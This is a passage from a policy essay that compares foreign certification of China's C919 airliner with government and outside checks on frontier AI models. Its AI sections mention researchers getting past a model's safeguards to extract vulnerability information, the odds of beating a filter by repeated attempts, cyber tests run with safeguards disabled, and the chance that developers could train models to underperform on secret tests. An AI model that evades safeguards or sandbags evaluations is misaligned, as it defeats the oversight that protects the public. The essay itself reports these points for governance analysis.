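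The legal scholar Anu Bradford applied the idea to the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). In a shorter version, *Exporting Standards* (2014), she argues that a government can set rules for the whole world without anyone's agreement if five conditions hold:

- it has a large market;
- it has the expertise and the legal powers to enforce its rules;
- it wants strict rules;
- the people or things it regulates cannot easily move elsewhere;
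- companies find it impractical to keep different standards for different markets.

Europe meets most of these conditions for airliners. EASA has the engineers and the power to refuse an aircraft, European passengers will stay in Europe whatever its rules, and a second design would need its own tests. But a market's size matters only relative to what the exporter can sell elsewhere. Bradford gives the example of a European directive on recycling cars and removing toxic metals from them. Japanese and Korean carmakers, which sold many cars in Europe, adapted to it. The directive had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost none there. COMAC, with no European sales and more than 500 orders at home, is closer to the American carmakers.

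Bradford also disagrees with the political scientist Daniel Drezner about what happens when great powers want different rules. Drezner expects rival standards, with each power recruiting allies until one side gives up. Bradford thinks the stricter standard will win wherever her conditions hold. The C919 partly supports both views. China's airworthiness code is still close to the Western ones, as Bradford would expect. But China now has a rival certificate and is recruiting countries to accept it, as Drezner would expect, and ITIF reports that China's "Air Silk Road" programme aims to align aviation rules and certification with partner countries.

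### Shipowners who choose their regulator

Shipping shows what can happen when companies can choose a lenient regulator. Every merchant ship flies a country's flag and must follow that country's safety, labour and environmental rules. A Greek-owned ship used to fly the Greek flag almost automatically. Some countries now sell the use of their flag to foreign owners with no other connection to them, an arrangement known as a flag of convenience.

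Container ships under flags of convenience made up 19.6 percent of the world's container tonnage in 1980 and 82.3 percent in 2019, according to Vuillemey's *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* (2020). To explain the rise, the paper follows 1,715 large merchant ships month by month until they were scrapped or sank. Owners were more likely to switch to a flag of convenience when freight rates were low. They were also more likely to change the flags of their other ships in the three months after losing one at sea, when money was suddenly tight. Vuillemey concludes that owners use these flags to cut costs, and that the flags have left the world with an older and riskier fleet. But part of the saving comes from lower taxes, so the figures overstate how much owners were seeking weak safety checks.

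Countries whose ports receive these ships have responded by inspecting them. Under one regional agreement, 26 European countries and Canada each inspect a share of visiting foreign ships, exchange the results and detain ships that fall far below the standard. DeSombre (2006) found in *Flagging Standards* that shutting out bad ships pushed the countries selling flags to raise their standards, while the traditional maritime countries lowered theirs somewhat by opening second, cheaper registers. She calls the result a race to the middle. The inspections kept standards from collapsing but did not hold every country to the strictest one.

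A shipowner can change regulators by registering a ship in another country, but COMAC can't do the same with the C919. An aircraft's first type certificate has to come from its State of Design, so COMAC could not get one from Liberia without moving its design organisation there. COMAC doesn't need to switch regulators, though, because its own government runs the regulator and China has a huge domestic market. A Liberian-flagged ship is of little use if ports like Rotterdam and Singapore won't admit it, but a C919 can spend its whole working life flying between Chinese cities.

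### A simple model of the manufacturer's choice

A small model shows how much foreign sales have to be worth before they protect safety. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates for COMAC. A manufacturer can build to the shared standard or to a weaker one that only its home regulator accepts. It gains by choosing the shared standard if

*pF* > *V* + *S*

where *F* is the profit on foreign sales that depend on the approval, *p* is the chance that a sound aircraft gets the approval on its merits, *V* is the cost of going through validation, and *S* is what the manufacturer would save by building to the weaker standard.

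Suppose 300 foreign sales are at stake, with a profit of $5 million on each, so *F* is $1.5 billion. (Boeing earned an average of just over 5 percent a year between 1970 and 2010, according to ITIF, and 5 percent of the C919's estimated price is $4.5 million to $5 million.) If *V* and *S* together come to $0.9 billion, the manufacturer builds to the shared standard only if *p* is above 0.9 ÷ 1.5, or 0.6. It would do so at *p* = 0.8, when it expects $1.2 billion from the foreign sales, but not at *p* = 0.4, when it expects $0.6 billion.

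Political refusals therefore weaken the manufacturer's incentive to make its aircraft safe. Suppose a sound aircraft would have a 0.8 chance of approval if engineers alone decided, but politicians block some of the aircraft the engineers would approve in order to keep out a rival's product. Once they block more than a quarter of those aircraft, the chance of approval, *p*, falls below 0.6 and the manufacturer stops building to the shared standard.

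The incentive can also disappear in other ways. Each later row of this table changes one thing from the first row, and the cost of complying stays at $0.9 billion.

| Situation | Expected profit from approval | Is it worth complying? |
|---|---|---|
| 300 sales depend on approval, *p* = 0.8 | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| Political refusals cut *p* to 0.4 | $0.6 billion | No |
| 100 of the 300 buyers no longer need the approval | $0.8 billion | No |
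| Approval and sales come three years later | $0.98 billion | Yes |
| Approval and sales come six years later | $0.8 billion | No |

The last two rows discount future profits at 7 percent a year. An honest but very slow regulator can therefore have much the same effect as a politically biased one. Each country that accepts the home certificate alone also reduces the number of sales that depend on the stricter foreign approval.

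A foreign regulator that gives way to pressure causes a different problem, because a manufacturer may then apply with a weaker aircraft and hope to get it approved. If the $0.9 billion consists of $0.3 billion for validation and $0.6 billion (*S*) for the higher standard, both kinds of applicant pay the $0.3 billion. Building the better aircraft is then more profitable only if (*p* − *a*)*F* is greater than *S*, where *a* is the weaker aircraft's chance of approval. Passengers' protection therefore depends on the difference between the two aircraft's chances of approval. With *p* at 0.8, *a* has to stay below 0.4. If pressure raises it to 0.5, the manufacturer expects to make $0.45 billion with the weaker aircraft and $0.3 billion with the better one.

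### When the manufacturer doesn't need the profit

A state-owned manufacturer may want foreign approval even if getting it loses money. If the government would pay *B* for the prestige, the condition becomes *p*(*F* + *B*) > *V* + *S*. At *p* = 0.4, where a private company would give up, *B* has to exceed $0.75 billion, which is about 1 percent of CSIS's $72 billion estimate of COMAC's state-linked finance up to 2020. The prestige of a European certificate could therefore easily keep COMAC working towards one after a private manufacturer had stopped.

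But prestige is less reliable than profit, because it depends on how the government sees the foreign regulator. Passing a hard and fair examination is an achievement, but if Chinese leaders came to believe that EASA would always refuse, repeated applications would be embarrassing. *B* could then fall to nothing, and they might find more prestige in doing without foreigners. That attitude already exists toward the engine. Guancha reported that Wang Jian, a former chief engineer at China Southern's Zhuhai base, said that China must have its own engine and that its importance goes far beyond commercial use, but that it did not have to replace all imported ones.

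State ownership also affects the burden of complying. COMAC can afford extra tests that a private company would resist, but its officials may care more about a promised delivery date than about money, in which case most of *S* is time. Foreign approval does little to offset that saving if the domestic deadline comes first.

### Who checks the regulators?

The model assumes that the foreign regulator can tell a sound aircraft from a weak one. Countries also need some way to judge the regulators whose certificates they accept. Three international checks help with this, but none examines in depth how a regulator approves aircraft designs.

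ICAO has audited its members' safety oversight since 1999. Auditors use a standard list of questions, 790 in the 2020 edition, covering eight areas that include airworthiness and accident investigation. A country's score is the share of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. The average was 68.67 percent at the end of 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. Airworthiness was the strongest area, at 82.5 percent, and accident investigation the weakest, at 56.1 percent. Only 44 percent of countries had an independent accident investigation authority, so China is one of many countries that let their aviation regulator investigate crashes.

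These audits are good at finding a regulator with no inspectors or no legal power to ground an unsafe airline. They are much less useful for judging a particular certificate. The questions about aircraft design apply only to countries that design aircraft, and they concern the regulator's system rather than any one finding. An auditor can confirm that the CAAC has a procedure for reviewing flight-control software without learning whether the CAAC missed a fault in the C919's. In the main score every question also counts equally, so a serious weakness in design approval might cost a country only a fraction of a percentage point. (ICAO calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety.)

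Scores can also go out of date. When ICAO compared repeat audits over ten years, scores had risen by an average of about 21 points in 50 countries and fallen by an average of about 15 in 39. Governments can have audits postponed, as happened with ten ICAO visits or reviews between 2022 and 2024.

China scored 90.19 percent in its 2024 audit, well above the average. It described its preparations for the airport part in a paper for ICAO's assembly, *USOAP-CMA Audit Experience Sharing by CAAC AGA Team* (2025). A team of 77 people divided the work into 203 tasks. From October 2023 more than 200 people worked on it, and five senior ICAO auditors held a practice audit. The CAAC also wrote or revised 40 documents, some of which filled gaps in its airport rules. Such preparation is legitimate and probably useful, but it means the score partly measures how well a country prepares for audits. If nearly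 all 790 questions applied to China, it fell short on about 77 of them, and the total doesn't show whether those concerned runway lighting or aircraft certification.

The American check starts when a foreign airline applies for a permit to fly to the United States. The Department of Transportation then asks the FAA to evaluate the airline's regulator. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change*, a team leader and at least one expert each in operations, maintenance and aviation law usually spend about a week with the regulator. They go through a checklist and look at a sample of its records. The regulator gets Category 1 if it meets the ICAO standards on all eight elements of safety oversight, and Category 2 otherwise.

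China was in Category 1 on the FAA's list of April 2025, which counts in the CAAC's favour. But the assessment behind that rating covers how well a regulator oversees its airlines' operations, and the assessment team doesn't have to include anyone who certifies aircraft designs. The rating therefore doesn't conflict with the long list of design subjects on which the FAA wanted more confidence in the CAAC in 2017.

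Since 2006, the European Commission has published the EU air safety list, a blacklist of airlines that may not fly to the EU. It can include every airline that a weak regulator supervises. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007 and lifted the last of those bans in 2018. Merpati's two serious MA60 accidents happened between those years. The list protected Europeans from poorly supervised Indonesian airlines, but it had no bearing on whether Indonesia should have accepted the MA60's Chinese type certificate.

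A country considering whether to register a C919 can use all three checks to rule out a clearly incompetent regulator, but they can't replace examining the evidence for the design. The FAA would presumably have done well on all three in 2017, when it approved the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software later contributed to two fatal crashes.

### The C919 as a test

At first sight, the C919 case fits the theory. China modelled its airworthiness code on the American one, and COMAC is still seeking European approval four years after it could start selling the plane at home.

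Expected profit alone doesn't explain COMAC's interest in Western certification very well. COMAC has no aircraft to spare for foreign buyers yet, so it must care about prestige or about exports in the 2030s, and probably both. Certification could also help it export outside Europe, since Chen reported that Malaysia Airlines' parent company prefers Western-certified aircraft.

China might well have adopted the shared code without any pressure from EASA, so its use of the code is weaker evidence than it looks that the need for foreign approval keeps safety requirements from eroding. A country that starts an airliner industry has several reasons to copy an existing code, even if it never plans to export. Writing a new one would take decades of experience that it doesn't have. Its foreign suppliers already design their parts to the American and European rules, and its own passengers benefit from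 requirements that past accidents have shown to be necessary.

If the need for foreign approval does restrain the CAAC, the effect should show up in how strictly it applies its published code. Foreigners can read the code, but they can't easily see whether an engineer accepted a weak analysis to meet a deadline. EASA's questions also came too late to shape most of the C919's design.

Foreign reviews could still improve the aircraft now in service. Suppose EASA asks COMAC to change the software that compares the C919's sensors. The CAAC could order the same change on every Chinese C919, and Chinese passengers would then benefit from a European review that their airlines didn't need. Or it could let COMAC make the change only on aircraft for export, which would make those aircraft safer but leave China's own requirements unchanged.

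COMAC's next aircraft, the wide-body C929, will be a better test because it is still in development, so COMAC could involve EASA in design decisions. If it does so even though it doesn't need European sales to cover its costs, that would be strong evidence that the wish for recognition affects how China builds airliners. If COMAC again settles the design with the CAAC alone and applies to EASA afterwards, foreign approval would look more like a way to increase sales.

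### When the protection works

The model and the history of shipping suggest that foreign approval protects safety only if four conditions hold.

**Countries can keep the product out.** An airliner is large, needs an airport, and has a registration that officials can check. An airline can't secretly add a C919 to a European register. An AI model that anyone can download is much harder to exclude. Even for aircraft, exclusion is only partial, because other countries must normally admit a visiting C919 that has a valid Chinese certificate of airworthiness.

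**The foreign markets are worth the trouble.** This is the weakest condition in the C919's case, because COMAC has orders at home and neighbouring countries may accept the aircraft without EASA approval. A Western agreement never to buy Chinese airliners, as ITIF proposes, would weaken it further. If the agreement removed half of the 300 sales in the model, the expected profit at *p* = 0.8 would fall to $0.6 billion, too little to justify complying. COMAC would have less reason to satisfy EASA even if governments said openly that the ban was about trade.

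**The standard is shared and hard to split into strict and weak versions.** If the home and foreign codes are nearly the same, most of the work for one approval also counts towards the other, which keeps *V* and *S* low. If the codes diverge, the manufacturer has to pay for two sets of evidence. It may then prefer to build two versions, in which case the foreign requirements would no longer protect passengers at home. Building two versions of an airliner is expensive but possible. The A320neo comes with a choice of two engines, as Guancha points out, and the C919 may one day have a Chinese engine at home and a Western one for export.

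**The gatekeeper is competent and impartial.** It has to recognise a weak aircraft and approve a sound one within a reasonable time, whatever its government thinks of the manufacturer's country. Impartiality is hard to maintain because a government that controls entry for safety reasons can easily use the same power for other purposes. An opinion article in Lloyd's List suggested that governments wanting to keep out ships under certain flags could extend port inspections "to the point of overt harassment" instead of passing a ban. Aircraft approval can be misused in the same way. China did this with the Airbus jets, if the press reports are right, and the House committee wants the FAA to do it with COMAC. Either government may gain from one such refusal, but the other country's manufacturers will then have less reason to believe that a safer aircraft would have been approved.

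## Who checks frontier AI developers at home, and does any other state check them again?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable in the world. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Alibaba are among the main Chinese developers. None of them needs anything like a type certificate for a new model, but their governments check some of what they release, under arrangements that had changed considerably by December 2026.

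| | What is compulsory | What evidence the state sees | Can it stop a release? | Its other duties towards the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal pre-release test, but an export licence if the Commerce Department demands one | Whatever developers volunteer | It did in June 2026, on disputed legal grounds | Promoting American leadership in AI |
| China | Security assessment and registration of services for the public | Data sources, test results, access to the service | Yes, for services offered to the Chinese public | Funding and promoting Chinese developers |
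| European Union | Documentation, plus risk assessment and incident reports for the most powerful models | Documents and, if officials ask, the model | No advance approval, but it can have a model withdrawn | Supporting European AI companies |
| United Kingdom | No pre-release test | Whatever developers volunteer | No | Attracting AI investment |

### The American framework that nobody outside can read

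President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme with these steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to set a threshold. A model above it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building crosses the threshold.
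3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together.

The 30-day period ends with a model's release to partners, so the government could see it well before the public does. The order also states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence.

The threshold concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, partly fills this gap. It has voluntary agreements to test major developers' models before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). But CAISI also has a commercial role. The Commerce Department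 renamed it in June 2025 and told it to resist foreign regulation of American AI that the department considered burdensome.

The government finished the framework in August but has not published it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, went to court to obtain the text (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026). One of them is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

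Some secrecy makes sense, because a developer that knew the hacking tests could train a model to do badly on them. But officials could keep the tests classified and still publish a rough screen based on computing power or capability, as Tech Policy Press suggests, so developers would know whether they were under review.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has a copy, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters most for a second check, because a foreign government can test a closed American model thoroughly only if the developer gives it access.

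### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a general-use model in the same class as its more restricted Mythos 5. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to get an export licence before any foreign national could use either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

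The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. With the right prompts, the model would identify software vulnerabilities that its filters should have kept it from revealing.

On 26 June the department let some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. CAISI had reviewed the new safeguards first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*.

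Anthropic said its new filters blocked the Amazon technique 99.9 percent of the time, CyberScoop reported, although they would also flag more harmless coding requests. If each attempt had an independent 0.1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). In practice the attempts would not be independent, and Anthropic could close the account long before the thousandth.

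The episode shows that the American government can take a model off the market within days, but that it had no settled procedure for doing so. The known trigger was research by another company rather than a government test, and it came after the model's public release. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke as both examiner and promoter of the industry, saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" and to strengthen American leadership in AI.

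### Licensing without a licensing law

The Commerce Department relied on export law, which was not written for this purpose. Its letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that could reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two parts of this approach as new.

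The order treated the model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce, covered only model weights, the trained numbers that make a model work. The order also treated remote access as an export. When a user in Toronto types a question into Fable 5, the weights stay on a server and only text crosses the border. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

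Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The main evidence is that on 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, although it had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

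The Center for American Progress leans left, and its argument comes with a long list of complaints about the president. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which is much friendlier to the administration's technology policy, reached the same conclusion in June. OpenAI called the restriction a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a repeatable process.

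"Licensing" fairly describes the government's power, but it makes the system sound more orderly than it is. American developers know that officials can object but, unlike a company applying for a licence in the normal way, may not know in advance what they must show. Conner worries that a president could use this discretion to favour friends or punish critics. He points out that the Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, although he accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate.

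The power may also be legally weak. After the president signed the order, Just Security argued that a mandatory permit system without plausible backing in statute would soon face trouble in the courts. Bills in Congress would replace some of this improvisation. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security testing, and another bill would have the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious incidents.

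California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. It does not give California the power to approve a model before release.

### China registers the service

China requires a check before a service opens to the public. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can ask where the training data came from and how the company labelled it, and can try the service themselves. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that opposes pre-approval in the United States, calls this a veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use and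 what those products may say.

TC260-003, the 2024 version of the technical standard behind the assessment, requires the provider to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, of which 90 percent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer. Most of the listed risks concern content, such as political material, discrimination and breaches of privacy.

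A chatbot that often breaks the content rules would fail the test. But one that gave 100 bad answers in 1,000 could pass, so the test is a poor way to detect rare and severe failures, such as helping someone write working attack code.

The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in China, so a company can develop a model, or publish its weights for foreigners to download, without registering a service at home. This system protects Chinese users more than foreign ones, but foreigners may benefit from some of the checks because Chinese developers usually offer both groups the same model.

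China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. These standards could cover training and the release of model weights, which registration mostly does not.

The Chinese government also has a large stake in its developers' success. According to the two American congressional committees that investigated Chinese AI in 2026, state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power help the leading companies withstand heavy losses. The government's stake is less extreme than it is in COMAC, because private investors own much of the AI industry and several developers compete, so China would still have other chatbots if the regulator refused one.

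### Europe's duties for foreign suppliers

The European Union has few frontier developers, the best known being France's Mistral, so its rules matter mainly for foreign companies. The AI Act of 2024 binds any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. American and Chinese developers generally have to appoint a representative in the Union, as they would for many other regulated products.

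All suppliers of such models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also keep technical documentation for regulators (the Act spares many open-source models this duty). Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must do the following:

- notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold;
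- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

The developer does this work itself. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. Companies that sign it agree to give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and, in many cases, to bring in independent evaluators.

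The Act as adopted gave the Commission enforcement powers over these models from 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, appoint outside experts, and ask for access to the source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

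On paper, this is the strongest right any government has to re-examine another country's models. The Commission does not need the American government's consent, and a developer that wants European customers cannot simply decline. But the Act does not require approval before release, and the AI Office does not appear to have published an evaluation of an American model. In December 2026 it had held its powers for only four months. The office also runs programmes to support European AI, which gives it a mild conflict of interest, because being strict with American models could help European companies but a strict reading of the Act could also burden them.

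### What British testers get to see

The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, does the most visible testing of another country's frontier models. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI investment to Britain. It has no legal power to demand access or block a release, so it works through agreements with developers.

On 1 December 2026 the institute published results for two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Both broke into its hardest simulated company network, which had no deliberately planted way in, unaided in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. However, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were trying to stop them, and a setup error had given them extra access at the start. Even so, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken in. The institute said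 the result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" cyber rating for both models.

OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about two weeks before the institute published its results. The institute may well have shared its findings with the company earlier, which is how such testing usually makes a model safer. But the public and other governments saw the results only after the model was in use.

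British testing also depends on Washington. The June order required a licence before any foreign national could use Anthropic's models, so as written it also applied to British officials. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, published by Just Security, says the order cut off allied governments from tools that might be vital to their security. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the executive order adds to this dependence by letting the American government preview models before any other partner. If the unpublished framework restricts sharing with foreign governments, the UK could lose the access its testing relies on, even if the developer were willing to provide it.

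### Testing together

The American and British institutes have tested models jointly since 2024, when they examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They did the same in July 2026 with a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Moonshot launched it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, so the public could read a foreign assessment a few days before the weights were due.

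One test used 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Models had to turn each one into a working attack, ideally one that could run any code. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu. But Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the most capable American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

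The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times.

Ten attempts are few. One success in ten is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The average number of steps is therefore better evidence of the gap. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements also limited the institutes to a small set of tests, and the simulated network was easier than a real one because nobody was defending it. The most useful finding for a potential user may be a simpler one: Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. (The testers had switched off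 the American models' safeguards, so the tests did not compare the two countries' protections.)

A wider network of government institutes, whose members include Japan, Singapore, Canada, Korea and the EU, has also run joint exercises since 2024. Their main purpose is to agree on how to test models, for example in different languages or when a model acts as an agent. This helps because two laboratories can get different scores from the same model if they use different prompts or time limits. The exercises do not commit any member to accept another's findings, and China does not belong to the network.

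### How CAISI measures Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are the most detailed published case of one state checking another's AI developers. CAISI can evaluate open-weight models without the developers' cooperation. In April 2026, it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on computers it had rented and tested it on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

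CAISI wanted one overall score, and a plain average would mix easy tests with hard ones. It used a method from school examinations instead, described in its report on the model, CAISI (2026). Each model *i* has an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)).

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On the scale that CAISI reports, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 13 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

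CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures put it level with American models only two months old. A few of the scores show that the choice of tests explains much of the difference.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 100% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
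| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 71% |

Someone who wanted help with mathematics would hardly notice the eight-month lag. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, which is reasonable, but different weights would give a different lag.

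Two of the tests where DeepSeek V4 did badly are not fully public. Developers can't train their models on the unpublished questions, but DeepSeek also can't repeat the tests to check for mistakes. It has to trust a laboratory whose government wants American companies to win.

There are some signs that CAISI's evaluation was fair. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly. It was also willing to publish a result that helped a competitor, reporting that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that an earlier evaluation had found three DeepSeek models behind on cost as well as performance and security.

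CAISI's choice of subjects is harder to explain as safety work. In a report on an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI noted that the model was heavily censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in English, which a foreign user would want to know. It also noted that people had downloaded the model only a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 in its first month. Download counts matter to a department that promotes American technology, but they have no bearing on whether a model is dangerous.

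CAISI's reports have no direct legal effect, so they neither bar a Chinese model from the United States nor clear it for use there. CAISI also tests only the finished model. It measures how well DeepSeek V4 hacks, but doesn't see how DeepSeek trained it, what the company's own testers found, or what the Chinese regulator asked.

### American companies that use Chinese models

Congress is worried that these checks are weak. On 20 November 2026, the House China committee and the Homeland Security Committee published a report on American companies' use of Chinese AI, a day after the China committee called for a ban on certifying Chinese aircraft. The two committees began investigating in April and obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Anysphere had reportedly built a model on one of Moonshot's, and Airbnb used Alibaba's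 Qwen for customer service, according to MeriTalk.

The report by the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee (2026) finds that Chinese open-weight models are already common in the American economy and hard to track. A company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies buy. The committees admit that the models are appealing because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best ones. They also say that no American open-weight model competes with them at that price and performance.

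The report's most alarming findings concern hacking. It says that in September 2026 an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The committees add that someone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

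This goes further than the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, which found in July that the Chinese model was well behind. Both can be true, because the Zhipu model is newer and comes from a different company. But the comparison with Mythos Preview comes from an unnamed American developer that has an interest in the result, so a published government comparison would be better evidence.

The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) is also a political document. Its title states its conclusion, and its foreword compares Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. Its recommendations are milder than the one for aircraft and include building an American alternative, finding out which models are in use, sharing information about threats and working with allies.

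Others have proposed a more regular check. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) argues against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. A report by the Center for a New American Security, which the Chinese site Huxiu published in translation in September, proposes that the Commerce Department issue a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese model release. The joint test of Kimi K3 took seven days from launch to publication and covered only hacking. Three days would probably be enough to find out whether a model's safeguards are easy to remove, but not to look for behaviour the developer deliberately hid.

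### Outside assessors by private agreement

The closest inspection of American developers may soon come from people outside government. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish.

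OpenAI announced its own version in mid-November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These assessors can examine things that CAISI never sees when it tests a Chinese model, such as how the developer uses the model internally before release. They could learn that the developer's engineers noticed a warning sign and went ahead anyway. A government tester with 30 days of access to the finished model would probably miss that.

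But the comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and they report to an authority that can restrict its business. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it, and if METR found a serious danger, it could publish its findings but could not stop the release. Redactions are a smaller problem, since readers can't tell whether a missing paragraph contained a trade secret or an embarrassing result. The assessors could reduce that doubt by stating in each report whether the redactions changed its conclusions.

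## Where does the comparison with AI hold, and where does it fail?

EASA can keep the C919 off European registers by withholding a certificate, a power METR lacks over AI models. Part of that power comes from the aircraft being large, expensive, slow to change and identifiable by a registration number. AI models differ in most of these ways, whether they are open-weight or closed. A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls or rents, and customers use it over the internet.

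*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) uses ICAO as one of its models for governing AI. It proposes a new system for states rather than studying one aircraft, so the comparison with the C919 in this table is an inference from the two cases.

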